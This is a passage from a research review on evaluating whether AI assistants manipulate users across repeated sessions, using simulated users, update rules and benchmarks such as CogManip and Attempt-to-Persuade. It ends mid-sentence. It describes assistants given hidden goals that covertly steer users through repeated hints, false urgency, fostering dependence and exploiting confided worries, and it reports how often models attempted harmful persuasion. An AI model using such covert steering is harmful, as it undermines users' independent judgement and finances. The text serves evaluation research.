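A change to a product can come close to random assignment. In the best case, the company gives a new version to a random selection of users and compares them with everyone else, which amounts to a repeated-contact trial inside a real product. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and opt in to any such experiment on emotional well-being. Assigning versions at random among those who opt in would keep the comparison fair, but those users might not be typical.

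If an update reaches some users earlier than others, researchers can compare how much each group changes. Suppose the share of conversations with signs of dependence rises from 2.0% to 2.6% among users who have the update and from 2.0% to 2.3% among users still waiting for it. The update would account for 0.3 percentage points of the first group's rise, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is risky if keen users get updates first.

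Without a group still waiting, the cause is much harder to identify. Sharma and colleagues looked at Claude conversations that users had given feedback on from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have caused this, but different people may also have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model.

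An outage takes the product away from everyone, whatever their mood, so researchers could compare how users feel during it with how they felt the day before. This would measure reliance fairly well but not persuasion, because someone the assistant had persuaded to distrust savings accounts would still distrust them while it was offline. When the companion app Soulmate shut down permanently, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. Those reports show that some users were deeply attached to the app, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

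### Who controls the data

OpenAI published the questions it used in its classifiers, and Anthropic published the prompts it used to produce its ratings, so other researchers can examine the methods but can't rerun them on the same conversations. OpenAI's staff analyzed the logs themselves, while their partners at MIT advised on the survey questions.

Companies have good reasons not to share private conversations, and privacy also limits what they look at themselves. But OpenAI's study shows that a company can follow individuals across sessions without anyone reading their messages. OpenAI linked classifier results to internal user identifiers and stored only the results. It lacked information about users' lives, including some basic facts such as gender. Academic surveys can collect this information, but they usually rely on people to remember how much they used a chatbot. Combining survey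 answers with company data requires users' consent and the company's cooperation.

Control over the data matters most if the company itself is the manipulator. In the savings example, the company that gave the assistant its hidden goal would also hold the logs that could expose it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that long-term monitoring also carries a risk, because a company could use a record of who is becoming dependent to keep them engaged.

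### Real consequences but no known goal

Some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or lost money after adopting false beliefs. No ethical trial could put participants at risk of that. Such cases are so rare that a trial with a thousand conversations might not contain one, and, as OpenAI points out, averages over a whole platform can hide effects on a small group of heavy users. A study of real products can find these people and examine what happened to them. It is much less certain how often chatbots cause similar harm to typical users. A 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats harms such as dependence as documented for some groups but not yet measured as causal effects in the population.

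The main weakness of a panel as a test of manipulation is that an ordinary product has no known manipulative goal. In a trial of the savings assistant, researchers would know which fund it was promoting and could measure whether people moved toward that fund. Researchers who follow users of an ordinary assistant don't know which of the users' thousands of beliefs to measure. Some of those beliefs will change over a year anyway, and a shift toward index funds could come from the assistant, the news or a relative.

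By contrast, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built their own companion chatbot, Day, and had 22 adults chat with it for a month. Day had a hidden strategy for each conversation. The strategies were fairly innocent, such as asking more about a person's feelings or changing the subject. Because the researchers had chosen the strategies, they could reveal them afterwards and ask participants what they had noticed. Some had felt pushed when Day kept probing.

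Finding no manipulation among millions of users would be evidence about the model's propensity to manipulate people, not its capability. Researchers can't release a product with instructions to manipulate the public, but they can give those instructions to a model that talks to simulated users.

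## How is a simulated user run across many sessions?

To simulate the month with the savings assistant, researchers have one language model play the customer and the tested model play the assistant with its hidden goal. A program passes messages between the two and keeps the records.

The procedure has eight steps, and each involves a choice that can create an effect or hide one.

1. Write a persona, a description of the person the model has to play. It might be a 58-year-old nurse with £20,000 in the bank and a dislike of salespeople. Researchers who write only lonely, trusting personas will probably find that manipulation works well. A varied set isn't a representative sample either. For a dataset of simulated insurance sales, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, had three experts pick 60 personas from 105 combinations of customer type, personality and income, partly for how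 distinct they were. An average over those 60 doesn't estimate an average over real customers.

2. Set the starting beliefs and trust. The nurse might rate the fund at 50 out of 100 and trust the assistant at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A persona that starts at 95 has almost no room to move up. One that starts with high trust lets the assistant skip the relationship-building that the test should examine.

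3. Run a session with the tested model. The choice here is what the simulated user talks about. In Kalla's trial, covert argument may have had little effect because the policy rarely came up. If the nurse's instructions mention her savings, she may raise them every evening, which removes that obstacle without anyone having decided to remove it.

4. Update the simulated user's state, meaning its recorded beliefs, trust and mood. The rule for doing this matters more than any other choice.

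5. Store a memory of the session for each side. An assistant that forgets the sister's operation can't build much of a relationship. The user's memory matters too. If it keeps only a summary such as "talked about bills", the hints about inflation disappear from it, and the simulated user can never react to how often they come.

6. Let simulated time pass. The program changes the date, and it may also weaken the effect of the last session or add an event such as a pay cut. In *LifeSim* (2026), each of 120 simulated users goes through a sequence of ten life events. Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *E2Sim*, add outcomes that arrive later, so that in a savings test the fund could lose money in week three. If nothing happens between sessions, the thirty evenings are really one long conversation with pauses.

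7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the month is over, then run the same personas with an assistant that has no hidden goal. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models slip out of an assigned role as a conversation gets longer, in one study within eight rounds. A simulated sceptic that slips back into a chatbot's usual agreeableness looks like a convert, and only the control group can reveal the difference.

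8. Score the transcripts and the change in the user's state. If researchers ask the simulated user for a rating during the conversation, the question itself can affect later replies. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, avoid this by copying the conversation, asking a yes-or-no question in the copy and then discarding it. Their score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so a simulated user with a 70% chance of answering yes and a 20% chance of answering no scores 0.5.

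### The rule that changes the user's mind

In a repeated-contact trial, researchers can estimate how much each session changes a person and how much of that change lasts. In a simulation, they set both, either by writing a rule or by having a language model judge how the user would feel.

Suppose the savings assistant gives a hint every third evening, ten in all, and each hint raises the nurse's rating of the fund by 2 points times her trust. Her rating starts at 50 and her trust at 0.5.

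| Rest of the rule | Rating after session 30 |
|---|---|
| Trust stays the same and nothing fades | 60.0 |
| Trust rises by 0.01 after every session | 63.1 |
| Trust rises by 0.01 after a session without a hint and falls by 0.1 after a hint, but never below 0 | 54.0 |
| Trust stays the same and a tenth of the total shift fades before each new session | 53.5 |

The assistant could send the same messages in all four cases. Slow manipulation can seem to work fairly well or hardly at all here, depending on a few numbers that nobody has measured.

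Liu and colleagues wrote out their rules for PersuArena, a set of 120 simulated persuasion scenarios. Pressure makes the simulated user more resistant, and bad experiences lower its trust more than good ones raise it. If the persuader uses the same strategy more than twice without progress, the user becomes permanently resistant to that strategy. These ideas come from published psychology, but Liu and colleagues say the specifics, including the threshold of two, are their own design choices. PersuArena's conversations last at most ten turns. If the same rule were applied over a month, the savings assistant would trigger this resistance on day 9, when it mentions inflation for the third time, and gradual steering might fail in the test only because the threshold was two.

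*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user built around a small network of connected beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans might support the belief that social media make people stupid. The program splits each message into separate claims, works out which beliefs each claim bears on and shifts their probabilities by a fixed rule, rather than leaving that judgement to a language model. A language model then writes the simulated user's reply.

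Moore and colleagues compared the belief-network user with an ordinary prompted model by testing six persuaders on each. Five were recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the sixth only repeated every turn that the claim was true or that it was false. This repetition ranked second of the six against the prompted model but last against the belief network.

A test of gradual steering is especially prone to this problem because the savings assistant makes the same point repeatedly. A control group wouldn't help, since only the assistant with the hidden goal repeats itself.

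### Three ways to build the user

The simplest simulated user is a prompted persona, an ordinary chatbot instructed to play the nurse. Akbulut and colleagues used prompted personas to measure propensity, and specified each persona's expertise and level of resistance.

A chatbot prompted to play a persona has to make up whatever the instructions omit, including how the nurse reacts to the tenth hint. Reloading the description before each session limits drift but can also erase real change. If the description still says on day 25 that the nurse dislikes salespeople, the chatbot may play her as she was on day 1. Chatbots also bring an assistant's habits to the role. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes how they tend to state everything they want in the opening message, even when instructed to reveal it gradually.

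*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user an explicit psychological state, kept as a written record in three parts. One part holds unresolved goals, a history of trust and a summary of the conversation. Another holds things that change slowly, such as values and the user's attitude to the assistant, and the third holds passing moods and worries. To produce each of the user's messages, a language model first updates the record based on the conversation so far, then writes a message that fits it.

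In a savings test, researchers could read this record after every evening and see when the nurse's trust changed. The language model would still determine how much trust a kind question adds. Wang and colleagues built the system to produce training conversations for assistants, and they describe the record as a set of control variables rather than a measurement of anyone's mind. The assistant in those conversations can also read the record. A manipulation test would have to hide it from the tested model, because it would reveal which worry to exploit.

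*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents the patient with a network instead of a record. The network contains thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which cause or reinforce others. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about problems, which leaves them more isolated and so more anxious. One model, the Observer, builds the network from a short profile, and another, the Actor, speaks as the patient. Up to 16% of the links start out hidden because the patient doesn't recognise or report them, but they can emerge during the conversation.

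The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases. To train the Actor, Li and colleagues had the Observer reconstruct the network from each finished conversation, then favoured the conversations whose reconstructions were closest to the original. This makes the simulated patient's behaviour consistent with the network, but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the network matches real patients. For a month-long test, researchers would also have to decide which links grow stronger or weaker between sessions.

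Li and colleagues also used 42 of these simulated users to look for safety failures in long conversations. GPT-4o showed the most risk, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers made the conversations long by prefilling, which means loading an earlier conversation into the tested model's context. This saves a lot of time, but the tested model may not have written its own side of that conversation. Prefilling can show how a model behaves on day 30 of a manipulative relationship, but not whether the model's own replies would have led to that point.

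The third approach is to train a model on real users' messages to predict what the user types next. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that such models matched real users' behaviour better than prompted assistants did. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares a successor, UserLM-2.0, with prompted models and several other trained simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds training on 2,155 conversations in which users explained why they had written each message and how they had understood the assistant's replies. Its simulator writes a thought before each message, and the assistant sees only the message.

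These models learn how people write within a conversation, but not how someone's opinion of a fund changes from week to week. The people who supplied the messages presumably weren't being manipulated over a month. A simulator could sensibly use a trained model for the wording and an explicit state for whatever has to last between sessions.

### A crisis at session 30

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a study of mental-health support, provides the most detailed example of the whole procedure. It simulated 60 sessions between a user and an assistant with a memory, and inserted a crisis at session 30, when the assistant had a long history to remember.

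Min and colleagues built the personas from the chatbot histories of 22 people, who had each donated at least six months of history, with a median of 364 sessions. A language model sorted the sessions by topic and condensed them into stages of the person's life, which the simulated user then went through. The researchers combined each history with two levels of health knowledge, six general tones of voice and six tones for health topics, which made 1,584 personas. They ran each persona through three versions of the simulation for each of three kinds of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm and acute anxiety), for a total of 14,256 simulations. In one version the crisis never happened, in another it happened but the user never mentioned it again, and in the third the user returned to it one to three times.

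When the user returned to the crisis, the program picked one of four scripts at random. Half the time the user was recovering, and otherwise they were stuck, torn between hope and despair, or claiming to be fine while showing signs of distress. Min and colleagues chose these proportions themselves. The scripts therefore determined the course of recovery, regardless of how good the assistant's advice had been.

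The simulated user's state had four stages, from acute crisis to rebuilding a routine, and the rule for updating it was unusually explicit. A user moved up one stage after two separate messages showed signs of progress from a list based on clinical guidance, and any new crisis returned them to the first stage. The assistant's memory held dated facts and summaries, and the assistant could add or delete facts after each session.

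Language models then judged whether each piece of advice suited the user's current stage. In conversations about the crisis, 7.4% of the advice was premature, such as long-term plans for someone who still needed immediate help, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same simulations. The assistant also often failed to follow up or help plan next steps, which a test of single replies would probably miss.

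The many simulations are all built from the histories of 22 donors. The 72 variants of one donor's history aren't independent users, so Min and colleagues pooled each donor's results before testing for differences.

To adapt this design to the savings example, researchers could replace the crisis with the fund recommendation and compare an assistant that befriends the user with a businesslike one. The simulation could show what the tested model does with a month of personal information. The update rule would mostly determine whether the simulated user moves their money. Min and colleagues similarly see simulation as much better for auditing what an AI would do than what a person would do.

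### Memory over simulated months

Memory benchmarks cover even longer periods. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, which follows ten simulated professionals for a week, a month or a quarter. A program first sets what each session will add, change or delete, such as a user's growing boredom with a film director, and saves the full state before and after. Language models then write a matching conversation, and three others check it. Each persona averages 155 sessions over a week and 1,991 over a quarter, or about 22 a day, compared with one a day for the savings assistant.

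Because the program records what is true at every point, Uddin and colleagues can penalise a model for relying on outdated information. The score for each answer is

max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *F*))

where *P* is the share of the relevant current facts that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, and λ is the share of all the criteria that concern outdated facts. If a question has three current facts and one outdated one, λ is 0.25. An answer that includes all four gets 1 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.75.

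The four language models and six memory systems in the study often reused outdated facts. Merin, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *MOMENTO*. In 161 customer-service tasks that span several sessions, AI agents tended to rely on a user's history instead of checking whether it was still accurate.

A model with a poor memory can seem worse at manipulation than it is. If the nurse spent her savings on a car in week two and the assistant recommends the fund anyway, the attempt fails because of the memory system and could succeed with a better one. A test of capability should therefore use the best memory system available. Memora couldn't measure manipulation, because its conversations are complete before the tested model sees them. It could show whether a model remembers a user's weak points, but not whether the model would exploit them over a month.

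### Starting from CogManip

As of early December 2026, no public benchmark appears to test manipulation itself across sessions. The closest is the insurance dataset by Kirti and colleagues, in which an agent tries to persuade each simulated customer to renew a motor policy at least once a year from 2015 to 2025. Their system remembers which appeals worked on which customer and why, information a manipulator would want. But the agent openly sells insurance, and the main scores, 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 with two models, measure how persuasive its replies are rather than how much they swayed customers.

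The *BeliefShift* benchmark (2026) has 2,400 histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions at least a simulated day apart, but it examines drift in the AI's beliefs rather than the user's. The *Agentic Relationship Harm* benchmark (2026) includes 40 scenarios of relational manipulation. Some involve repeated contact, but the benchmark supplies the earlier contact as short written excerpts instead of simulating it.

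The best starting point may be *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for single conversations. It has 1,000 scenarios, written with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 200 each on emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, shopping and life planning. Each scenario includes a user profile with psychological vulnerabilities, a situation, an opening question and an instruction that only the tested model sees. GPT-4o plays the user for four turns.

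GPT-4o also acts as the judge. It rates 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, including false urgency, faked authority and encouraging dependence, so a conversation can score up to 150. The judge reads each reply from the tested model and the private reasoning the model writes before it. A separate index, from 0 to 1, measures how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement.

Of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable in general. Across the 65 combinations of model and scenario type, more manipulation was associated with less resistance (correlation −0.89). This is weaker evidence that the strategies work than it looks, because GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations. After finding a lot of manipulation in a conversation, it may also have been more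 likely to judge that the user gave in.

To extend CogManip to a month, researchers could keep the profiles, hidden instructions and strategies. They would need decisions that can stay open for weeks, such as whether to change career, along with a saved state and a memory for each side. The judge would have to read the whole month's conversations together, including the tested model's private reasoning, which might reveal a plan that its messages don't. The comparison groups would be the same as in a trial with people.

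### Measuring the simulated mind or the tested model

CogManip uses its simulated user to measure both what happened to that user, with a resistance index, and what the tested model did, with strategy scores.

Any measure of how far a simulated user's views moved depends on the assumptions in its persona and update rule. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to persuade the simulated users in PersuArena, and it won full agreement in 52.5% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best model without such training. The model may have become more persuasive, or it may have learned what these simulated users give in to. Its skill carried over to simulated users built on other language models, so it doesn't depend on the quirks of a single language model, but those users follow the same written rules.

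The alternative is to use the simulated user only to draw out the tested model's behaviour. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, did this in its Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation, described in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). One model is told to persuade, another plays a user with an initial belief, and a third checks whether the first model's messages contain a persuasion attempt. The 600 topics range from whether cake is better than pie to kidnapping people for ransom. On the most harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade the user in about 30% of cases. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the time, but almost never after the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples.

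Kowal and colleagues ignore whether the simulated user changes its mind, because they don't think language models can reliably simulate human beliefs. They also argue that an attempt matters even if it fails on one listener, because it might work on someone more vulnerable and because, for crimes such as terrorism, even a very low success rate is enough to cause serious harm.

This use needs less realism because the simulated user only has to give the tested model something plausible to respond to. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a model plays a user who tries to form a one-sided emotional bond with the tested model over up to 12 turns, and the score depends only on how far the tested model goes along with it. The simulated user can also be a fixed script. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a script of 30 messages, one per day, from a man who gradually becomes psychotic. Researchers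 sent it to fifteen models, so the models are easy to compare. But the script doesn't adapt to the replies, so a model that handled day 10 well still received the same, more delusional message on day 11.

Simulated users still need to be somewhat realistic. The tested model has no reason to build trust if the user confides everything in the first session, or to apply pressure if the user never hesitates. The model might also behave better if it detects that it is talking to another model.

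Counting manipulation attempts can't show whether they would succeed. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, heavier use of manipulative tactics didn't reliably change more minds. The count can also miss attempts that look innocent, such as the savings assistant's remarks about inflation.

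## Do simulated users respond as people do?

To predict whether manipulation would succeed, a simulated user has to change its mind when a person would, and by about as much. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people in the UK and the US ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, and some versions of the assistant had a hidden goal. For example, when people asked whether to start investing, the harmful version had a commercial goal. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100, such as whether investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky.

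Four language models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-4o did best, but its typical error was 20 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

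The models' average errors were much smaller and differed in direction. GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low, Gemini 2.0 Flash's were 2.1 points too high, and Llama 3.1 70B's were 2.8 points too high. DeepSeek-V3.1's were about right. A small error can still mislead if it is larger in one group than another. Llama overestimated the change more when the assistant had a harmful goal than when it had a benign one, so it would have exaggerated the effect of harmful manipulation. Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently improve their predictions.

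The models in this study had an easier task than a simulated user has. They only had to read the conversations, including the person's messages, which are probably the best clue to whether the assistant convinced the person. A simulated user has to write those messages itself. Newer models might do better at both tasks.

### Simulated targets of persuasion

Other studies used models in place of people. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models the demographics and personality scores of 341 people from an earlier experiment, so that each model could simulate each person. In that experiment, people rated a statement about immigration or fuel, saw what others thought of it and then had a chance to change their rating.

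The twins changed their ratings more than the people did. In 11 of the 12 models, the twins' changes also followed the opinions shown more closely than people's did, and in eight of those the difference was statistically significant. How much a person changed their ratings was only weakly related to how much their twin did. All 12 were open models, some very small, so the leading models may be less suggestible.

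Similar problems appear when the influence comes from arguments. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired 391 people with simulated twins and showed both the same three comments on subjects such as universal basic income. The people's views shifted only slightly, toward more balanced positions, and the twins reproduced these shifts poorly. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used online discussions in which people had said which replies changed their view. Language models' answers matched theirs only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

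Simulations sometimes get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested messages about pro-environmental behaviour. Its simulated participants responded to persuasion techniques in broadly the same direction as people, but the simulated changes were much larger. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) looked beyond persuasion and found that half of the effects in human studies disappeared or reversed in simulation. It also found that 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size, with more too large than too small.

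A simulator can also match people well in one test and fail badly in another. Moore and colleagues compared their belief-network user and two prompted users with 76 people who had discussed a single claim with an AI. Each simulated user started with beliefs similar to a real person's, and the researchers measured how far apart their final beliefs were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the belief network and about 0.145 for both prompted users. Predicting from another person with similar starting beliefs was no more accurate, with an error of 0.151.

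The three simulators look equally good on this evidence, but both prompted users are susceptible to repetition and the belief network is not. Repetition moved the prompted users more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition raised a prompted user's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments barely changed it. A check against human data can miss such a flaw if the human conversations don't include the tactic that exposes it.

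### Evidence from ordinary tasks

Most of the detailed comparisons come from tasks such as customer service, where success is easier to measure than a change of mind. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The AI agent serving them succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

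The simulated customers were easier to serve because they gave more details at the start, stayed polite and pushed back less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Training on real users' messages didn't solve the problem either. UserLM-8B, a model trained that way, scored 62 out of 100 for overall similarity to people. The best simulator scored 76, and one group of people scored 93 when compared with others. Zhou and colleagues think UserLM-8B had trouble following complicated role instructions. When they told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, its overall score fell from 71 to 65.

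The choice of simulator can change the result even when the tested model stays the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's success rate as the agent was 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If two developers used different simulators to test their models for manipulation, a gap of this size between the models might be due only to the simulators.

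Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Some of this gap is expected, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. But the average gap between simulated and human success rates was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points). A manipulation test with the same weakness could give a roughly correct average while misjudging the effect on the people most at risk.

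Simulated users can push back too much as well as too little. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time after both. Two Claude simulators distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, but pushed back far more often overall, one of them after half of the challenges.

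Luna's reactions depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21% of the time when another model judged the assistant correct and 49% of the time when that model judged the assistant wrong. For real users, the figures were 19% and 24%. Luna sometimes disputed the belief it was supposed to hold. Such a simulated user would probably accept the savings assistant's true but selective remarks about inflation, but catch lies more often than a person would. A test could therefore overstate how effective manipulation with true statements is compared with lying.

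Simulated users also differ from people in how they divide up a task. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 human conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and learning with 1,856 simulated ones. In most of these settings, simulated users were more likely than people to ask for a complete plan at once instead of working through it step by step. A user who asks for a whole budget in one message gives the savings assistant fewer natural openings for manipulation than one who returns to the budget every evening.

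A simulated user's recorded feelings may not change during a conversation. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) had simulated users rate their own state from 1 to 5 on four measures, including progress toward their goal and emotional fit with the assistant. With a generic rating scale, all four ratings stayed the same throughout 8% of conversations for one model and 82% for another. Unchanging ratings were much rarer when the researchers defined each rating and required evidence for it, but they tested that version on different models, which may explain some or all of the improvement.

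### Errors that exaggerate manipulation and errors that hide it

An error matters most when it affects the hidden-goal and control groups differently. If simulated users rate every fund 5 points too high, both averages rise by 5 and the difference between them stays the same. The errors below matter more because they change how simulated users react to the manipulation.

| How simulated users may differ from people | Likely effect on a manipulation test |
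|---|---|
| They change their beliefs more and conform more (Proma and colleagues) | Exaggerates persuasion |
| Bare repetition moves them (Moore and colleagues) | Exaggerates gradual steering |
| They cooperate and reveal details early (Zhou and colleagues) | Exaggerates manipulation that uses personal information |
| They rarely leave a conversation (Huang) | Exaggerates persuasion, because people who felt pushed might have left |
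| They dispute false claims more than people do (Huang) | Hides the effect of lying |
| Their recorded state never changes (Hong and colleagues) | Hides relationship-building, and any loss of trust |

More of the known errors exaggerate manipulation than hide it, but a simulation can still underestimate it because a single error can outweigh the others. For example, if the nurse's recorded trust stays at 0.5 all month, a test of relationship-building will show no effect, however skilled the assistant is.

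### When the treatment changes the imagined person

Even a simulated user that reacts realistically can give a misleading comparison. In a trial with people, the savings assistant can't change how much money someone had before the month began, or whether they already owned shares. But a language model playing the nurse has only a short description and fills in the rest during the conversation, partly from what the assistant says.

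A language model has learned from text in which different kinds of people have different kinds of conversation, so it infers the person it is playing from the conversation. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that this makes a simulated experiment more like an observational study than a randomised trial. In their example, two health coaches talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach uses technical language, so the model may start to play a serious athlete, while with the other coach it may play someone less active. If the less active man is more satisfied, that may be because he is easier to please, not because his coach is better.

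The same thing could happen in the savings test. An assistant that keeps mentioning inflation might lead the model to imagine a nurse who already follows the markets. Suppose there are two types of nurse. Those interested in investing rate the fund at 70 and the others rate it at 40, and nothing the assistant says changes either rating. The average in each group is

average rating = (share interested × 70) + (share not interested × 40).

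If the model simulates an interested nurse in 30% of control runs and 50% of hidden-goal runs, the control group averages 49 and the hidden-goal group averages 55. The simulation then shows a 6-point effect even though the assistant persuaded nobody. Random assignment prevents this error with real people. The error could also lower the measured effect, if the hints led the model to simulate someone suspicious of salespeople.

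Lin and colleagues test for the problem by asking simulated users about things that the treatment couldn't have changed. In one experiment, an assistant spoke either favourably or unfavourably about a book. The researchers then asked the simulated users about their race, citizenship and politics, and whether they had heard of the book before. For several models, the answers differed between the two groups.

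Lin and colleagues measure the difference by adding up the gaps between the groups' shares and halving the total. In the savings example, that gives ½ × (|0.5 − 0.3| + |0.5 − 0.7|), or 0.2. A value of 0 would mean identical shares, although chance alone produces a value somewhat above 0 in a small sample. The measure can miss a difference if the questions have little to do with the outcome. For example, asking about citizenship might not reveal that one group consists of keen investors.

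Their partial fix is to write the missing details into the persona and run both groups again. Adding details often reduced the distance between groups, and the estimated effects changed before levelling off, which suggests that the first estimates were partly wrong. The fix didn't work for every model. General facts such as income and region sometimes increased the distance, while details specific to the subject were more useful. In the savings test, the persona should therefore specify whether the nurse has ever owned shares. The fix can't guarantee equal groups, because the model can still fill in anything the persona leaves out, and thirty evenings give it much more to infer from than one conversation.

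### How errors grow over a month

A simulator's small error in one session can become large over thirty. Suppose each session moves a real person 1 point toward the fund, and 90% of the accumulated shift remains at the next session. The table compares this person with two simulated users who both move 1.2 points per session but retain different shares of the shift between sessions.

| After session | Real person (90% survives) | Simulated user A (95% survives) | Simulated user B (80% survives) |
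|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 18.8 | 6.0 |

After one session, both simulated users overstate the effect by 20%. By the end of the month, user A shows almost twice the real effect and user B shows less than two-thirds of it. Comparing simulated users with people after a single session therefore can't show whether the month-long result will be too high or too low.

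This example assumes that the conversations stay realistic, but the simulated user's replies also affect what the tested model does next. If the nurse confides too much on day 2, the assistant can refer to it on day 3, which may lead her to confide still more. By day 20, the assistant could be talking to someone with a history no real person would have. None of the comparisons above appears to have followed people and their simulated twins over separate days, so how fast such errors grow is unknown.

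Running the simulation more times doesn't remove these errors. Suppose the true effect of the savings assistant is 6 points, the simulator's average effect is 10 and individual ratings have an SD of 20. With 100 runs in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 10 goes from 4.5 to 15.5 points, which includes the true effect. With 10,000 runs in each group, it goes from 9.4 to 10.6, which doesn't. The extra runs reduce the random error but not the 4-point bias, so they make a wrong estimate look more trustworthy.

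Using several different simulators helps only with the errors they don't share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models simulate survey respondents in 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and averaging their answers does not remove this shared part. About two-thirds of it was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between countries, but the rest did not. In a manipulation test, simulators that all overreact to repetition would agree with one another and still give the wrong difference between the groups.

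### Correcting a large simulation with a small trial

Researchers can estimate the bias in simulated responses if they also test some people. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using language models in research, recommends using simulated subjects to supplement a human sample rather than replace it. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many predictions with a few real measurements.

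For the savings test, researchers would run a large simulation and a small trial with the same two versions of the assistant. Each person in the trial would have a simulated twin in the same group. The estimate for each group is then

estimate = mean of simulated outcomes + mean human-minus-simulated difference on matched cases.

Suppose the large simulation gives an average rating of 62 with the hidden goal and 51 without it, an apparent effect of 11 points. In the trial, people in the hidden-goal group rate the fund 5 points lower than their twins do, and people in the control group rate it 1 point lower. The corrected averages are 57 and 50, so the corrected effect is 7 points.

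The correction works on average whatever made the simulation wrong, whether the twins were too agreeable, responded to repetition or became keen investors halfway through. But it requires that the people in the trial are a random sample of the population the simulation represents, and that the researchers build those people's twins the same way as the other simulated users.

The human data limit how precise the correction can be. With a very large simulation, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between people and their simulated twins. Let *c* be the correlation between human and simulated outcomes within a group. If both vary by the same amount, the variance of those differences is 2(1 − *c*) times the variance of the human outcomes. When *c* is below 0.5, the differences vary more than the human outcomes do, so the human data alone would give a more precise estimate.

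They can avoid this by giving the simulated outcomes less weight. If they multiply every simulated outcome in the formula by *c*, the variance falls to 1 − *c*² times that of the human outcomes. At best, then, a trial with *n* people is as informative as one with

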